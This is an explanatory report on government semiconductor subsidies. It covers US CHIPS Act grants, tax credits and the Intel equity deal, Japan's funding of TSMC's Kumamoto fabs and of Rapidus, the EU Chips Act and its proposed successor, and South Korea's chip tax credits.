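# CHIPS for America and the international semiconductor subsidy race

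## How chip subsidies work and what the United States has paid for

CHIPS for America is a U.S. Department of Commerce program that pays companies to build semiconductor factories and carry out chip research in the United States. Congress authorized it in a defense law for fiscal year 2021 and funded it through the CHIPS Act, which President Biden signed on August 9, 2022. The European Union, Japan, South Korea and China have large programs of their own. Only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments often try to attract the same ones.

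### How an AI chip is made

Chipmaking has three broad stages, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), an audit of the program by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress. Engineers first design the chip in software. A factory, called a fab, then builds it on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Finally, another plant cuts the wafer into separate chips, tests them and packages them so they can connect to a device.

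Often no single company does all of this. Nvidia designs AI processors but owns no fabs, so it hires a foundry (a company that makes chips designed by others), usually the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The industry calls each generation of manufacturing technology a process node and names it in nanometers (nm). A smaller number means a newer generation, though the numbers long ago stopped matching the size of any part of the chip. In 2026 the leading edge, meaning the newest nodes in volume production, is 3 nm and 2 nm. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make processors at or near it.

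A fast processor is of little use for AI if data reaches it too slowly, so chipmakers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. HBM consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another, with very short connections to the processor. SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. Joining the processor and memory into one unit requires advanced packaging, and TSMC does most of that work for AI chips in Taiwan. A country with a leading-edge fab may therefore still have to ship its wafers overseas to have them made into working AI chips.

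### Why governments pay

The first reason for the subsidies is dependence on Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory. A blockade, a war or a bad enough earthquake could cut off most of the world's supply of AI processors. The US share of worldwide chipmaking capacity fell from around 37 percent in 1990 to about 10 percent in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). ITIF's *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025) puts the US share of capacity for advanced processors, those below 10 nm, at practically nothing in 2022 and cites a forecast of 28 percent by 2032. ITIF is a Washington technology think tank that favors the subsidies.

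The other reason is cost. In 2020 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' lobby, estimated that building a fab and running it for ten years cost about 30 percent more in the United States than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore, and 37 to 50 percent more than in China. They attributed 40 to 70 percent of the difference to other governments' incentives, or 12 to 21 percentage points of a 30 percent gap.

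The SIA was campaigning for subsidies when it published those figures, so they deserve some caution. If other countries' subsidies make up around half of the gap, an American subsidy can close it, but only until the others raise theirs. In July 2025 Lisa Su, chief executive of the chip designer AMD, gave a smaller figure, saying that chips from TSMC's plant in Arizona would cost AMD 5 to 20 percent more than the same chips from Taiwan. But she was comparing prices to a customer, and the US government had already helped pay for the plant, so her figure does not show what the plant would cost to build and run without that help.

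### Four ways to pay

Governments use four main tools, and they differ in what they cost the state and in who loses if a project goes wrong.

The simplest subsidy is a grant, which the state does not get back. If demand collapses after the fab opens, the company loses its own investment and the public loses the grant. The state can protect itself by paying after the company has built what it promised.

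A loan costs the state far less than a grant of the same size, because most borrowers repay. The cost is the expected loss from defaults, plus any discount on the interest. Congress allowed Commerce to set aside $6 billion of the CHIPS money to support up to $75 billion in loans and loan guarantees, or about eight cents for each dollar lent or guaranteed. The company carries more of the risk, since it owes the money whether or not its chips sell.

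An investment tax credit cuts a company's tax bill by a set percentage of what it spends on a fab and its equipment. Officials don't choose which companies receive the credit, and a company has to spend the money first. The government doesn't control the total cost, so if companies spend twice as much as the treasury expected, the credit costs twice as much.

In an equity deal, the state receives shares in return for its money. The final cost depends on the share price, and the state can make a profit. But it also bears part of the company's losses, and it owns part of a business whose competitors it also regulates and subsidizes.

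### The grants

The CHIPS Act provided $39 billion for manufacturing incentives and $11 billion for research. Congress later reserved $3.5 billion of the manufacturing money for Secure Enclave, a separate program to supply leading-edge chips to the military and intelligence agencies. GAO found that by July 15, 2026, Commerce had awarded about $31.7 billion in direct funding (grants and similar payments) to 24 companies for 49 projects, or 89 percent of what was available. Foreign companies can apply, but they must spend the money in the United States and accept ten-year limits, called guardrails, on expanding in China and other countries of concern.

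Getting an award took a long time. If Commerce liked the project a company proposed, the two sides signed a nonbinding preliminary memorandum of terms. Commerce then examined the company's finances and plans before negotiating the final contract. It signed its first memorandum in December 2023 and its first final award in September 2024, more than two years after the act became law in August 2022. Samsung and TSMC delayed fabs while they waited, and TSMC named uncertainty over the grant as one of the reasons. But a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that companies were already hiring in anticipation of subsidies in June 2021, when the Senate passed an early version of the bill. Comparing the industry before and after August 2022 will therefore miss part of the subsidies' effect.

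Officials tried not to pay more than a project needed. When they set a company's grant, they counted the tax credit it expected to receive. For 27 of the first 40 projects, they also negotiated upside-sharing, which requires the company to hand over part of its profits above a set threshold. This was meant more to encourage honest profit forecasts than to raise revenue, since a company that understates its expected profits to win a larger grant may have to give some of it back later.

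Commerce then pays the money in stages as the company meets milestones listed in its contract, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or reaching a minimum level of production. Each milestone has an anticipated date, which the company can miss without penalty, and a due date, after which it loses the payment. If the company has not finished the whole project by its clawback date, Commerce can demand back what it has already paid.

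The Congressional Research Service lists the awards from the records of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of Commerce that administers the program. These are the four largest:

| Company | Final award | Amount (up to) | Change since |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | November 2024 | $11.565 billion, including $5 billion in loans | Company raised its planned investment |
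| Intel | November 2024 | $7.865 billion | Government took shares; milestones removed |
| Micron | December 2024 | $6.165 billion | Raised to $6.44 billion in June 2025 |
| Samsung | December 2024 | $4.745 billion | None announced by July 2026 |

Excluding TSMC's loan, these four companies account for about four fifths of all direct funding. About 59 percent of the money awarded by January 2025 was for leading-edge processors and other logic chips, and about 20 percent was for leading-edge memory. About 10 percent was for chips made on older nodes, whose shortage stopped car factories in 2021.

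By April 2026 Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion, or 42 percent of what it had awarded by then. Intel had received $7.865 billion of that under special terms, and all other recipients together had received a little over $5 billion. Eleven companies had completed 24 milestones, all by their due dates. Another 125 milestones were still in progress, nine of them past their anticipated dates.

President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that it should "get rid of" the act, and argued that tariffs would bring in factories without grants. Congress kept the act, and the administration began renegotiating grants instead. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in June 2025 that a grant of 4 percent or less of a project's value seemed more appropriate. Samsung's grant was 12.8 percent of its planned $37 billion investment. TSMC and Micron got below 4 percent by announcing larger investments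 while keeping their full grants, and Micron received another $275 million. Announcing a larger investment lowers the percentage immediately, but the extra fabs will take years to build and the companies may change their plans.

### The tax credit

For most recipients, the tax credit is worth more than the grant. When the credit rate was still 25 percent, the Daily Herald reported that Micron expected about $11.3 billion in credits for two fabs in New York, compared with $6.1 billion in grants. At today's rate of 35 percent, the same spending would earn about $15.8 billion in credits. The credit is refundable, so a company that owes less tax than the credit is worth receives the difference in cash.

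In the tax and spending law of July 2025, Congress raised the credit's rate to 35 percent for buildings and equipment that companies put into service after the end of 2025. The original forecasts of the cost look far too low. In 2022 the Congressional Budget Office expected the credit to cost $24.3 billion, according to *CBO Estimates "Chips-Plus" Bill Would Cost $79 billion* by CRFB, a group that campaigns for smaller deficits. In 2024, with construction booming but before Congress raised the rate, the Peterson Institute for International Economics estimated that the cost could pass $85 billion.

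The Joint Committee on Taxation (2025), which estimates the cost of tax bills for Congress, projected that raising the tax credit from 25 to 35 percent would cost $14.9 billion through 2034. That implies the committee expected about $150 billion of qualifying investment after 2025, on which the full 35 percent credit would come to roughly $52 billion. This rough calculation ignores any construction prompted by the higher rate, but it suggests that the tax credit is larger than the entire $39 billion grant program.

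The same law kept the credit's deadline, so a company must still begin construction by December 31, 2026, to qualify. A company that meets the deadline can keep earning the credit as it installs equipment in later years, which is why the committee's table shows costs well into the 2030s.

Congress had not extended the credit by mid-November 2026, and there was little sign that it would before the deadline. An extension has support in both parties. Leddy, in *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*, reported that Mike Crapo and Ron Wyden, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, called for one on August 5. One House bill would continue the credit through 2031 and widen it to the materials that go into chips. SEMI, a trade association for chip equipment and materials companies, lobbied to extend the credit by several years. According to Bloomberg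 Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025), OpenAI had asked a year earlier for a much broader credit that would cover data centers, AI servers and parts of the power grid.

Opponents say the industry no longer needs the help. In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) calls the credit a subsidy for data centers and urges Congress to let it expire on schedule, which would require no action. In *Republican Hopes Fade for Passing Major Lame-Duck Priorities*, Rosenberg (2026) reported that the House could barely muster a majority for votes after the November elections. On November 30, Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026) quoted a list of the bills lawmakers still hoped to pass in under three weeks, which did not include the chip credit. Lawmakers could still attach the credit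 to a larger bill or revive it in 2027.

### From grants to ownership

In August 2025 the government became Intel's largest shareholder. In November 2024 Intel had won a $7.865 billion grant (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces CHIPS Incentives Award with Intel*, 2024), and it was also due $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave. The government agreed to release the $5.7 billion still unpaid from the grant and the Secure Enclave money, $8.9 billion in total, in return for 9.9 percent of the company. It can buy another 5 percent at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing business.

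Intel also benefited, because Commerce deleted the milestones that the company had not yet reached and agreed to treat every project as complete once Intel had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs. Intel had already spent that much, so Commerce immediately declared all six projects complete, although the company does not expect to open its planned Ohio fab until 2030. The government thus gave up its main way to make Intel build specific factories by set dates.

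The deal has done very well as an investment so far. GAO valued the shares at $44.6 billion on July 15, 2026, about five times their value at the time of the deal. The administration defends such stakes by arguing that if taxpayers carry the risk, they should share in the gains. Intel's finance chief gave another reason for the deal, saying it would discourage the company from selling its fabs. But the gain exists only on paper until the government sells, and a high share price does not guarantee a working leading-edge fab.

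Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who drafted the foundation of the CHIPS Act, objected that the law was never meant to let the government take a large stake in Intel or any other major company (Nazzaro, 2026, *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*, The Hill). The law's wording gives Young some support because it lists direct funding, loans and loan guarantees as ways to help pay for fabs, but not shares. Intel warned investors that the courts, Congress or a later administration could void the deal. Other critics fear favoritism, since a government that owns part of Intel has a reason to steer customers and contracts to it.

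Commerce has since made shares a factor in new manufacturing awards. USA Rare Earth, a mining and magnet company, gave the government $277 million in stock for a $277 million grant, and warrants (rights to buy more shares at a set price) for a loan. If the shares are fairly priced, such a grant is barely a subsidy, because the company has sold part of itself and the money does little to offset the higher cost of building in America.

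The change has gone furthest in research. Commerce had promised $7.4 billion to Natcast, a nonprofit set up to run a national semiconductor research center with shared laboratories. In August 2025 the department canceled the agreement, saying that Natcast's creation had violated federal law. This and other cancellations freed $7.8 billion of the $11 billion research budget. Commerce now offers the money mainly to individual companies, and its revised terms (NIST, 2026) allow it to ask for shares, warrants, patent licenses or royalties in return.

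On July 29, 2026, Commerce signed letters of intent with seven companies for up to $874 million, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry that makes chips with older manufacturing processes, would get up to $300 million to place optical connections next to AI processors. Kepler would get up to $245 million for a new type of AI memory, and Multibeam up to $140 million for advanced packaging. The other four companies would get up to about $189 million combined.

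companies besides GlobalFoundries and Kepler, counting Multibeam, would share up to $329 million. In each case the government would take a minority stake without control, which NIST justified as a way "to enhance the return for the U.S. taxpayer."

Commerce must still examine each company and approve the final terms before a letter of intent becomes an award. In the autumn, it finalized some research awards for other projects. On September 8 it awarded GlobalFoundries up to $375 million toward a domestic foundry for quantum computing chips (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with GlobalFoundries*, 2026). On November 24 it awarded the quantum computing company Diraq up to $38 million (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq*, 2026). Between those dates, Commerce signed four more letters of intent worth up to $389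 million, two of them with companies developing fusion power (Evertiq, *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards*, 2026).

Commerce has a firmer legal basis for taking stakes in companies here than it had with Intel, because Congress told it to set up an investment fund for chip start-ups. Congress also required a research center run jointly with industry and a national program for advanced packaging, but GAO found in August 2026 that Commerce had no detailed plan for either and had spent about 5 percent of the research money in four years.

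## Japan and the European Union: paying to bring factories in

The United States already had Intel and Micron when it began paying for fabs. Japan and the European Union had chipmakers too, but none that could make leading-edge processors. Japan's share of the world chip market had fallen from about half in the 1980s to less than 10 percent, and Europe's chipmakers had specialized in older nodes for cars and industrial machines. Japan and the EU both offered foreign companies money to build fabs, and Japan also set out to create its own leading-edge chipmaker.

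### Kumamoto

TSMC's first fab in Japan, in Kumamoto on the southern island of Kyushu, began production in December 2024. Sony, Toyota and the car-parts maker Denso own minority stakes in it. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) approved up to ¥476 billion for the fab in June 2022, roughly 40 percent of the $8.6 billion TSMC then expected it to cost, at that month's exchange rate. In 2024 METI offered up to ¥732 billion for a second fab next door, about 35 percent of a planned $13.9 billion. In return, TSMC has to keep producing for at least ten years and raise output when chips are scarce.

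On October 16, 2026, METI approved TSMC's revised plan for the second fab. TSMC had intended to make 48,000 wafers per month there at 6 to 12 nm, along with some 40 nm chips, according to Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026). It now plans to start with 6,000 wafers per month at 3 nm in December 2028, which would be the first 3 nm production in Japan. TSMC changed the plan because it expects more demand for AI chips.

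The cut looks larger in wafer counts than it is, because a 3 nm wafer costs far more to make and sells for far more than a 12 nm wafer. A 12-inch wafer has room for about 60 of the largest AI processors. If TSMC's fab made nothing else, its 6,000 wafers a month would hold about 360,000 of these processors, including defective ones.

The approval also covers only a first phase. TSMC wants to add capacity later with more government support, and the fab's final size will depend on how much support it gets. METI has put the money in its budget request for fiscal 2027. The ¥732 billion was METI's offer for the old plan, so the state's share of the new fab's cost is still undecided.

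In exchange, Japan is giving up some production capacity and a range of chips. METI also let TSMC drop 12 to 16 nm chips from the first fab, which will make 45,000 wafers per month at 22 to 28 nm instead of the 55,000 originally planned across both ranges. Together, the two fabs will start with about 51,000 wafers per month, half of what TSMC once promised, and will make nothing between 22 nm and 3 nm. Carmakers use chips in that range for driver assistance and in-car computers, and shortages in the car industry were one reason for the subsidies.

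Kyushu's chip output has jumped 60 percent as TSMC expands there, and investment and hiring have risen sharply (Wang, 2026, *Kyushu chip output jumps 60% amid TSMC expansion*), but local companies have won only a limited share of the spending. Regions that attract a fab often have this problem because chipmakers prefer equipment and materials they have already tested in their other fabs, and a new supplier can take years to qualify. TSMC is also expanding its work in Japan on advanced packaging, chip design and image sensors (Wang, 2026, *TSMC expands Japan footprint with 3nm fab, advanced packaging push*). This may give Japanese suppliers more openings.

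### Rapidus

Rapidus is a much bigger gamble. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and the telecom group NTT, founded it in 2022 as a leading-edge foundry. Japan's own makers of logic chips had stopped at about 40 nm, and Rapidus wants to go straight to 2 nm using technology developed with IBM. It plans to begin mass production at its fab in Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido, in fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2028.

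Published totals for the Japanese government's support of Rapidus differ because some leave out the shares it bought. By June 2026 the government had given the company roughly ¥2.4 trillion for research and development and had bought ¥250 billion of shares, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt invests more in chipmaker Rapidus* (2026). TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026) put the total at ¥2.6 trillion. The figures agree if the research support is about ¥2.35 trillion before rounding.

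METI plans to buy another ¥400 billion of Rapidus shares, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026), with ¥150 billion in each of fiscal 2027 and 2028 and ¥100 billion in fiscal 2029. This would bring the government's shareholding to ¥650 billion. METI is also considering ¥300 billion of other assistance for fiscal 2027. If all of this goes ahead, total government support will reach about ¥3.3 trillion.

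The shares are meant to make banks more willing to lend. 권 (2026) reported in *日정부, 라피더스에 2029년까지 2.1조원 추가 출자 검토* that Rapidus wants to borrow about ¥2 trillion from commercial banks to expand its production lines. Shareholders lose their money before lenders do, so government equity makes the loans safer for banks and leaves more of the risk with taxpayers. The government normally limits itself to 11.5 percent of the votes to avoid interfering in management, but it can take up to 60 percent if Rapidus gets into financial trouble. Rapidus plans to go public around fiscal 2031, which would give the government a chance to sell its shares.

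Nori Chiou, an investment director at White Oak Capital, said Rapidus's biggest problem is who will use its fab, according to 凤凰网's *日本斥资1000亿，豪赌2nm* (2026), a Chinese version of a Reuters report. An executive at one potential customer said the customer already has its chips made by TSMC and cannot move everything to Rapidus, because it might not be able to go back if the new partnership failed.

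The other worry is yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. An analyst at the brokerage Iwai said it was very hard to run a fab around the clock at a steady yield and still make money, and that even Samsung was struggling. A government official said that nobody would know for ten years whether Rapidus had succeeded, and that no one could take responsibility for the result.

Rapidus's chief executive, Atsuyoshi Koike, replies that one or two leading-edge chipmakers are far too few to meet demand. His argument has some merit. Akira Minamikawa, an analyst at the research company Omdia, expects TSMC to keep most of the market, but thinks the remaining 20 percent includes many customers that TSMC turns away or serves last because their orders are small. In October Rapidus announced that it would work with 17 companies, including the design-software maker Synopsys, to help customers design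 chips for its fab.

But Koike's argument addresses only the doubts about demand. Companies that can't get capacity at TSMC will still avoid a supplier whose chips arrive late or don't work. Small orders also might not be enough to fill a fab with ¥2 trillion of loans to repay.

### The 2023 Chips Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Chips Act in February 2022, during the chip shortage, and it took effect in September 2023. The act was meant to help the EU meet an earlier goal of roughly doubling its share of world chip production, by value, to 20 percent by 2030. *The European Chips Act* (Lotito, 2026) reviewed the act's first three years for the European Parliament.

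The Commission promoted the act as a €43 billion plan, but the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025) counted only about €4.5 billion under the EU's direct management. The rest has to come from member states and from investors attracted by the public money. The auditors also counted €43 billion that they expected chip companies to invest, for a total of €86 billion. This is why critics sometimes put the EU's contribution at 10 percent (of €43 billion) and sometimes at 5 percent (of €86 billion).

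With so little to spend, the EU influences fabs mainly through its rules on subsidies. EU law generally forbids member states to favor companies with state aid unless the Commission approves it. Under the European Chips Act, the Commission can approve aid for a "first-of-a-kind" fab, which brings in a technology or product the EU doesn't yet have on a comparable scale. Even a fab using older nodes can qualify, because it only has to be new to Europe.

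The member state may pay up to the full funding gap, which is the smallest subsidy that would make the project worth building for the company. In return, the company may have to fill orders for critical sectors first during a shortage.

By late November 2025 the Commission had approved aid for 11 projects worth more than €32 billion in public and private investment. Annual investment in EU chipmaking was about five times what it had been before the act. But most of the fabs were still under construction or preparing for production, and companies complained about slow, overlapping national and EU procedures.

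### Magdeburg and Dresden

Two projects in eastern Germany show how differently these subsidies can turn out. Intel planned two leading-edge fabs in Magdeburg. In Dresden, TSMC is building a fab for older nodes with the European companies Bosch, Infineon and NXP.

| | Magdeburg | Dresden |
|---|---|---|
| Planned investment | €30 billion | More than €10 billion |
| German aid | €9.9 billion offered | €5 billion approved in August 2024 |
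| Aid as share of cost | About a third | Up to half |
| Nodes | Intel's newest | 12 to 16 nm and 22 to 28 nm |
| Outcome | Canceled in July 2025 | Production planned for late 2027 |

Intel agreed on the aid with the German government in June 2023. The company was already losing money on its factories and needed outside customers to fill new ones. It put the project on hold in September 2024 and canceled it in July 2025, when its new chief executive said that Intel had invested too much, too soon, without enough demand. Germany lost time on the project but had not paid out any of the aid.

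The Dresden project is less ambitious and safer. Bosch, Infineon and NXP each own 10 percent of the venture, and all three sell chips to the car industry, so the fab's part-owners are also likely customers. TSMC had already made chips on the fab's nodes for years. At full capacity the fab should produce 40,000 wafers per month. The Commission approved the aid because no other fab in Europe offered the same combination of technologies to outside customers. The fab won't add to Europe's supply of AI processors, which TSMC makes on much newer nodes.

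The EU has one advanced processor fab, in Leixlip, Ireland, where Intel makes mainly its own processors on its Intel 4 and Intel 3 nodes. Europe lacks a leading-edge foundry like TSMC. Intel recently announced another €5 billion of investment in Ireland, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Chips Act 2.0 Finally Match Resources to Rhetoric?*

### The auditors' reality check

In April 2025, a few months before Intel canceled its Magdeburg project, the European Court of Auditors concluded that the EU was very unlikely to reach its 20 percent target. The EU's share of the global chip value chain by revenue was 9.9 percent in 2019 and 9.8 percent in 2022, and the Commission forecast only 11.7 percent for 2030. Annemie Turtelboom, who led the audit, called the target "essentially aspirational" and said that the EU would have to roughly quadruple its capacity by 2030 to meet it (van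 Gerven, 2025, *EU Chips Act “needs a reality check,” say auditors*).

The auditors blamed the way the Commission had prepared the act. It had not carried out a full impact assessment or studied why its previous chip strategy, from 2013, had failed. Aid was also slow to arrive. Of 13 potential first-of-a-kind fabs, the Commission had approved four, and six more were in negotiations. The auditors also blamed a lack of money. For comparison, the world's three leading chipmakers invested around $430 billion between 2020 and 2023, according to All About Industries' *European Court of Auditors criticizes*.

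The auditors also warned that the money was concentrated in a few large companies, so one canceled project could hurt the whole sector (EUbusiness). Their warning was soon borne out when the €30 billion Magdeburg project was canceled. It would have been worth almost as much as the 11 projects the Commission had approved by November 2025 combined.

The Commission's own evaluation, which Lotito reviewed, cited a projection that the EU's manufacturing capacity would grow by 38 percent by 2030, but that its share of world capacity would stay at about 8 percent because other regions would grow just as fast. That share isn't directly comparable with the auditors' figures, which measure revenue. In September 2025 all 27 member states called the 20 percent target unrealistic and too broad.

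The AI boom has made the target even harder to reach. World chip sales are on course to grow by 90 percent in 2026, to $1.51 trillion, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026). AI systems and their memory account for much of the increase, and Europe makes little of either, so its chipmakers could increase their sales strongly and still lose market share.

### Chips Act 2.0

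On June 3, 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the act. In its *Framework of measures for strengthening the Union’s semiconductor ecosystem* (2026), the Commission said the two main problems were that the EU depends too heavily on other countries to design and make chips and is poorly prepared for shortages. The EU gets almost all its chips below 5 nm, including AI chips, from the United States and Asia. The Commission also admitted that the first act had concentrated on supply. It paid for research lines and fabs but did little to find customers for them, so some of the new capacity could sit idle.

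The new proposal therefore tries to create demand. Public bodies could buy innovative European chips early, while "demand accelerators" would connect chipmakers with industries that need their products. When governments buy equipment for critical infrastructure, they could consider the security of its chip supply as well as its price. The Commission would also extend first-of-a-kind status to chip design, materials, manufacturing equipment and advanced packaging.

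Faster permits are another part of the plan. The Commission estimates that planning and permitting an advanced fab takes 7.5 months longer in the EU than in competing countries, and that each year of delay adds about 5 percent to the cost. Eliminating the extra 7.5 months would therefore save about €625 million on a €20 billion fab, or roughly 3 percent. That is small compared with the aid governments have been paying.

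For leading-edge chips, the main instrument is the "strategic project," a large investment across several countries that the EU could help fund directly. The Commission's top priority is a plant for AI processors and other chips, which would be the EU's first to combine leading-edge manufacturing with advanced packaging. The Commission suggests that pilot production could start between 2030 and 2033; volume production would come later.

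The proposal itself contains almost none of the money, though it includes about €70 million for a platform on which companies would share information about their supply chains. Van Gerven (2026) reported in *EU Chips Act 2.0 draft drops front-end manufacturing priority* that the Commission hopes for €120 billion of public and private investment. Most of the EU's contribution would depend on its 2028–2034 budget, which is still being negotiated. Industry has asked for €30 billion to €60 billion reserved for chips, according to Evertiq's *Europe’s Chips Act 2.0 must start with demand* (2026), by Joonas Mikkilä of the trade group Technology Industries of Finland.

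Critics disagree about what the money should buy. The German Marshall Fund, a Washington-based think tank, argues that Europe's industry mostly needs chips made on older nodes, so a leading-edge fab would be a poor use of scarce funds. It would rather strengthen companies the rest of the world depends on, such as the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. Mikkilä wants to start with companies that design chips for cloud computing, telecoms and defense, and build an advanced foundry once they can supply it with orders.

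Both have a point about customers, as Magdeburg showed. But a leading-edge fab can export, so it doesn't have to rely on Europe's factories as buyers. The Commission's stronger argument is about security, because a country with ASML's machines but no leading-edge fab can't make its own AI processors if imports stop. Protecting against that costs tens of billions of euros, and the proposal doesn't settle how much protection Europe should buy.

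The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, rejected the first assessment for Chips Act 2.0 in January 2026, partly because it didn't make clear how independent the EU wanted to be in different types of chips. The board accepted a revised version in March but still found too little analysis of the risk of wasting money. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026) noted in November that the revised assessment still lacked operational objectives, which will make it harder to judge whether the law has worked.

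The proposal is now with Parliament's industry committee. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must agree on a text before it becomes law. On December 4 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, was still urging them to reach a deal quickly, according to the European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen presents Chips Act 2.0* (2026).

### Why Japan got a 3 nm fab

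The choice of company mattered more than the size of the subsidy. Germany offered Intel €9.9 billion for Magdeburg, while METI's original offers for both Kumamoto fabs came to about ¥1.2 trillion, or roughly €7.5 billion at 2024 exchange rates. But Germany tied its leading-edge plans to Intel, which was short of both money and foundry customers, while Japan had TSMC, which had more orders for AI chips than it could easily fill.

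Timing also helped Japan, because TSMC already had a fab under construction in Kumamoto when demand for AI chips surged and could change what it would make there. In principle TSMC could do something similar in Dresden, but its partners there joined to get chips for cars and industry and have much less use for 3 nm chips.

Japan could also respond faster than the European Union because one ministry negotiates with the company, approves the plan and requests the money. In the EU, a member state provides most of the money but needs the Commission's approval to spend it.

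Weak local demand is only part of the explanation. European cloud and AI companies buy few advanced chips made in Europe, but Japan has few large AI chip designers too, and TSMC can ship wafers from Kumamoto to customers elsewhere. Location probably matters more. Kumamoto is a short flight from Taiwan, and Japan has many of the world's leading suppliers of chip materials and equipment. Companies and other groups consulted by the Commission said that fabs in Europe cost more to build and run than fabs in East Asia, and benefit less from nearby suppliers and other chipmakers.

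Japan's lead is still modest. It has a commitment for 6,000 wafers per month from December 2028 and will have to pay more to get a larger fab. The EU's equivalent is a proposed pilot plant that would open in 2030 at the earliest and depends on a budget that member states have not yet agreed on.

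## South Korea and China: supporting the chipmakers they have

South Korea already had advanced fabs, so it did not need a foreign company to build them. Samsung and SK hynix make most of the world's HBM, and Samsung also makes leading-edge processors. China has large chipmakers too, though its most advanced processors are several generations behind. Both governments mainly support their existing chipmakers, South Korea by cutting their taxes and China by buying shares in them.

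### Korea's tax credit

The K-Chips Act of March 2023 raised the tax credit for spending on chipmaking equipment from 8 to 15 percent for large companies and from 16 to 25 percent for small ones. Extra investment in 2023 could earn another 10 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and the CHIPS Act* (2023). In February 2025 the National Assembly's finance committee approved a further increase, according to Asia Business Daily's *Tax Law Amendment Including Increased Semiconductor Tax Credit Rate Passes Finance Committee*. The full Assembly then passed it, raising the rates to 20 percent for large companies and 30 percent for small ones.

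Suppose a large company bought ₩10 trillion of equipment in 2023, after averaging ₩8 trillion a year. The basic credit was 15 percent of ₩10 trillion, or ₩1.5 trillion. The extra 10 percent applied only to the ₩2 trillion increase and added ₩200 billion, for a total of ₩1.7 trillion. The same purchase would earn ₩2 trillion at South Korea's current rate and ₩3.5 trillion in the United States.

Unlike the American credit, Korea's is not refundable. A company that owes too little tax to use the credit has to carry it forward to later years. SK hynix made a heavy loss in 2023, when the extra 10 percent applied, so the credit gave the company little help when it most needed cash.

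Korean governments long avoided cash grants. Officials argued that other countries paid grants because they lacked fabs, whereas Samsung and SK hynix were already building at home. Grants to two of the country's richest companies would also have been hard to defend in the annual budget. Even so, a 2021 White House review, cited by the Congressional Research Service, estimated that Korean subsidies cut the cost of owning a fab by 25 to 30 percent.

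Critics on the left called the K-Chips Act a gift to the conglomerates, since Samsung and SK hynix do most of the country's chip investment and would have done much of it anyway. The AI boom has strengthened that objection, because both companies now have large profits to set the credit against. The total cost of the country's tax breaks is also rising. 김 (2026) reports in *비과세·감면 정비, 국회서 줄줄이 후퇴…국세감면 내년 첫 100조 돌파 전망* that lawmakers dropped or softened many of the cuts the government proposed this year, and that tax breaks for individuals and businesses together could pass ₩100 trillion for the first time in 2027.

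### Power, water and permits

Korea's Semiconductor Special Act took effect on August 11, 2026. It lets the government designate chip clusters and help provide their power, water and roads. It also allows chip projects to be exempted from the preliminary feasibility study that large public works normally have to pass. The act creates a special budget account for the industry and a committee, chaired by the president, to plan the support.

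The chipmakers' association welcomed the act but said its success would depend on how quickly power and water arrived, according to 이 (2026), in *'반도체 특별법' 본격 시행…업계 “인프라 신속 지원이 성패 좌우*. Fabs can't run without enough of both, even if their owners save on tax.

Lawmakers removed one of the industry's main requests, an exemption for research staff from the 52-hour workweek limit. The Korean semiconductor engineers' society says the limit could hurt the country's technological competitiveness.

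The state also supports chipmakers through the National Growth Fund, which lends to and invests in advanced industries. The fund's target is ₩150 trillion, half from government-guaranteed bonds and half from private investors and financial institutions. Chip companies share the fund with other industries, and a draft rule would add space and quantum technology, according to The Korea Herald's *Tax credits for strategic product manufacturers, legal framework for mega-regional industrial zones* (2026).

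### A credit for chips sold at home

금, 장 and 조 (2026) reported in *'전기차 국내생산 세액공제 신설' 조특법 개정안 본회의 통과* that on December 2, 2026, the National Assembly passed a tax credit for producing goods in Korea. The government had proposed it in August for six fields, including chips and batteries, and lawmakers added electric cars in November.

The K-Chips Act rewards a company for buying equipment, while the new credit rewards it for each unit it makes and sells. *'한국판 IRA' 시동…반도체·로봇·배터리 등 생산기업에 세제 혜택* (박, 2026) gives the example of a company that makes a million chips a year and earns a credit of ₩100 on each. Under the government's proposal, the company would save ₩100 million in tax near Seoul, ₩130 million in most of the provinces, and ₩150 million in the most favored areas.

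The August proposal capped the credit at half of a year's eligible production costs, or half of the company's total investment in the equipment minus earlier credits, whichever was lower. A company could not claim both this credit and the investment credit on the same equipment. The credit would start in 2027, shrink from 2034 and end after 2036, according to *2026년 세제개편안 발표* (2026), a summary by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim.

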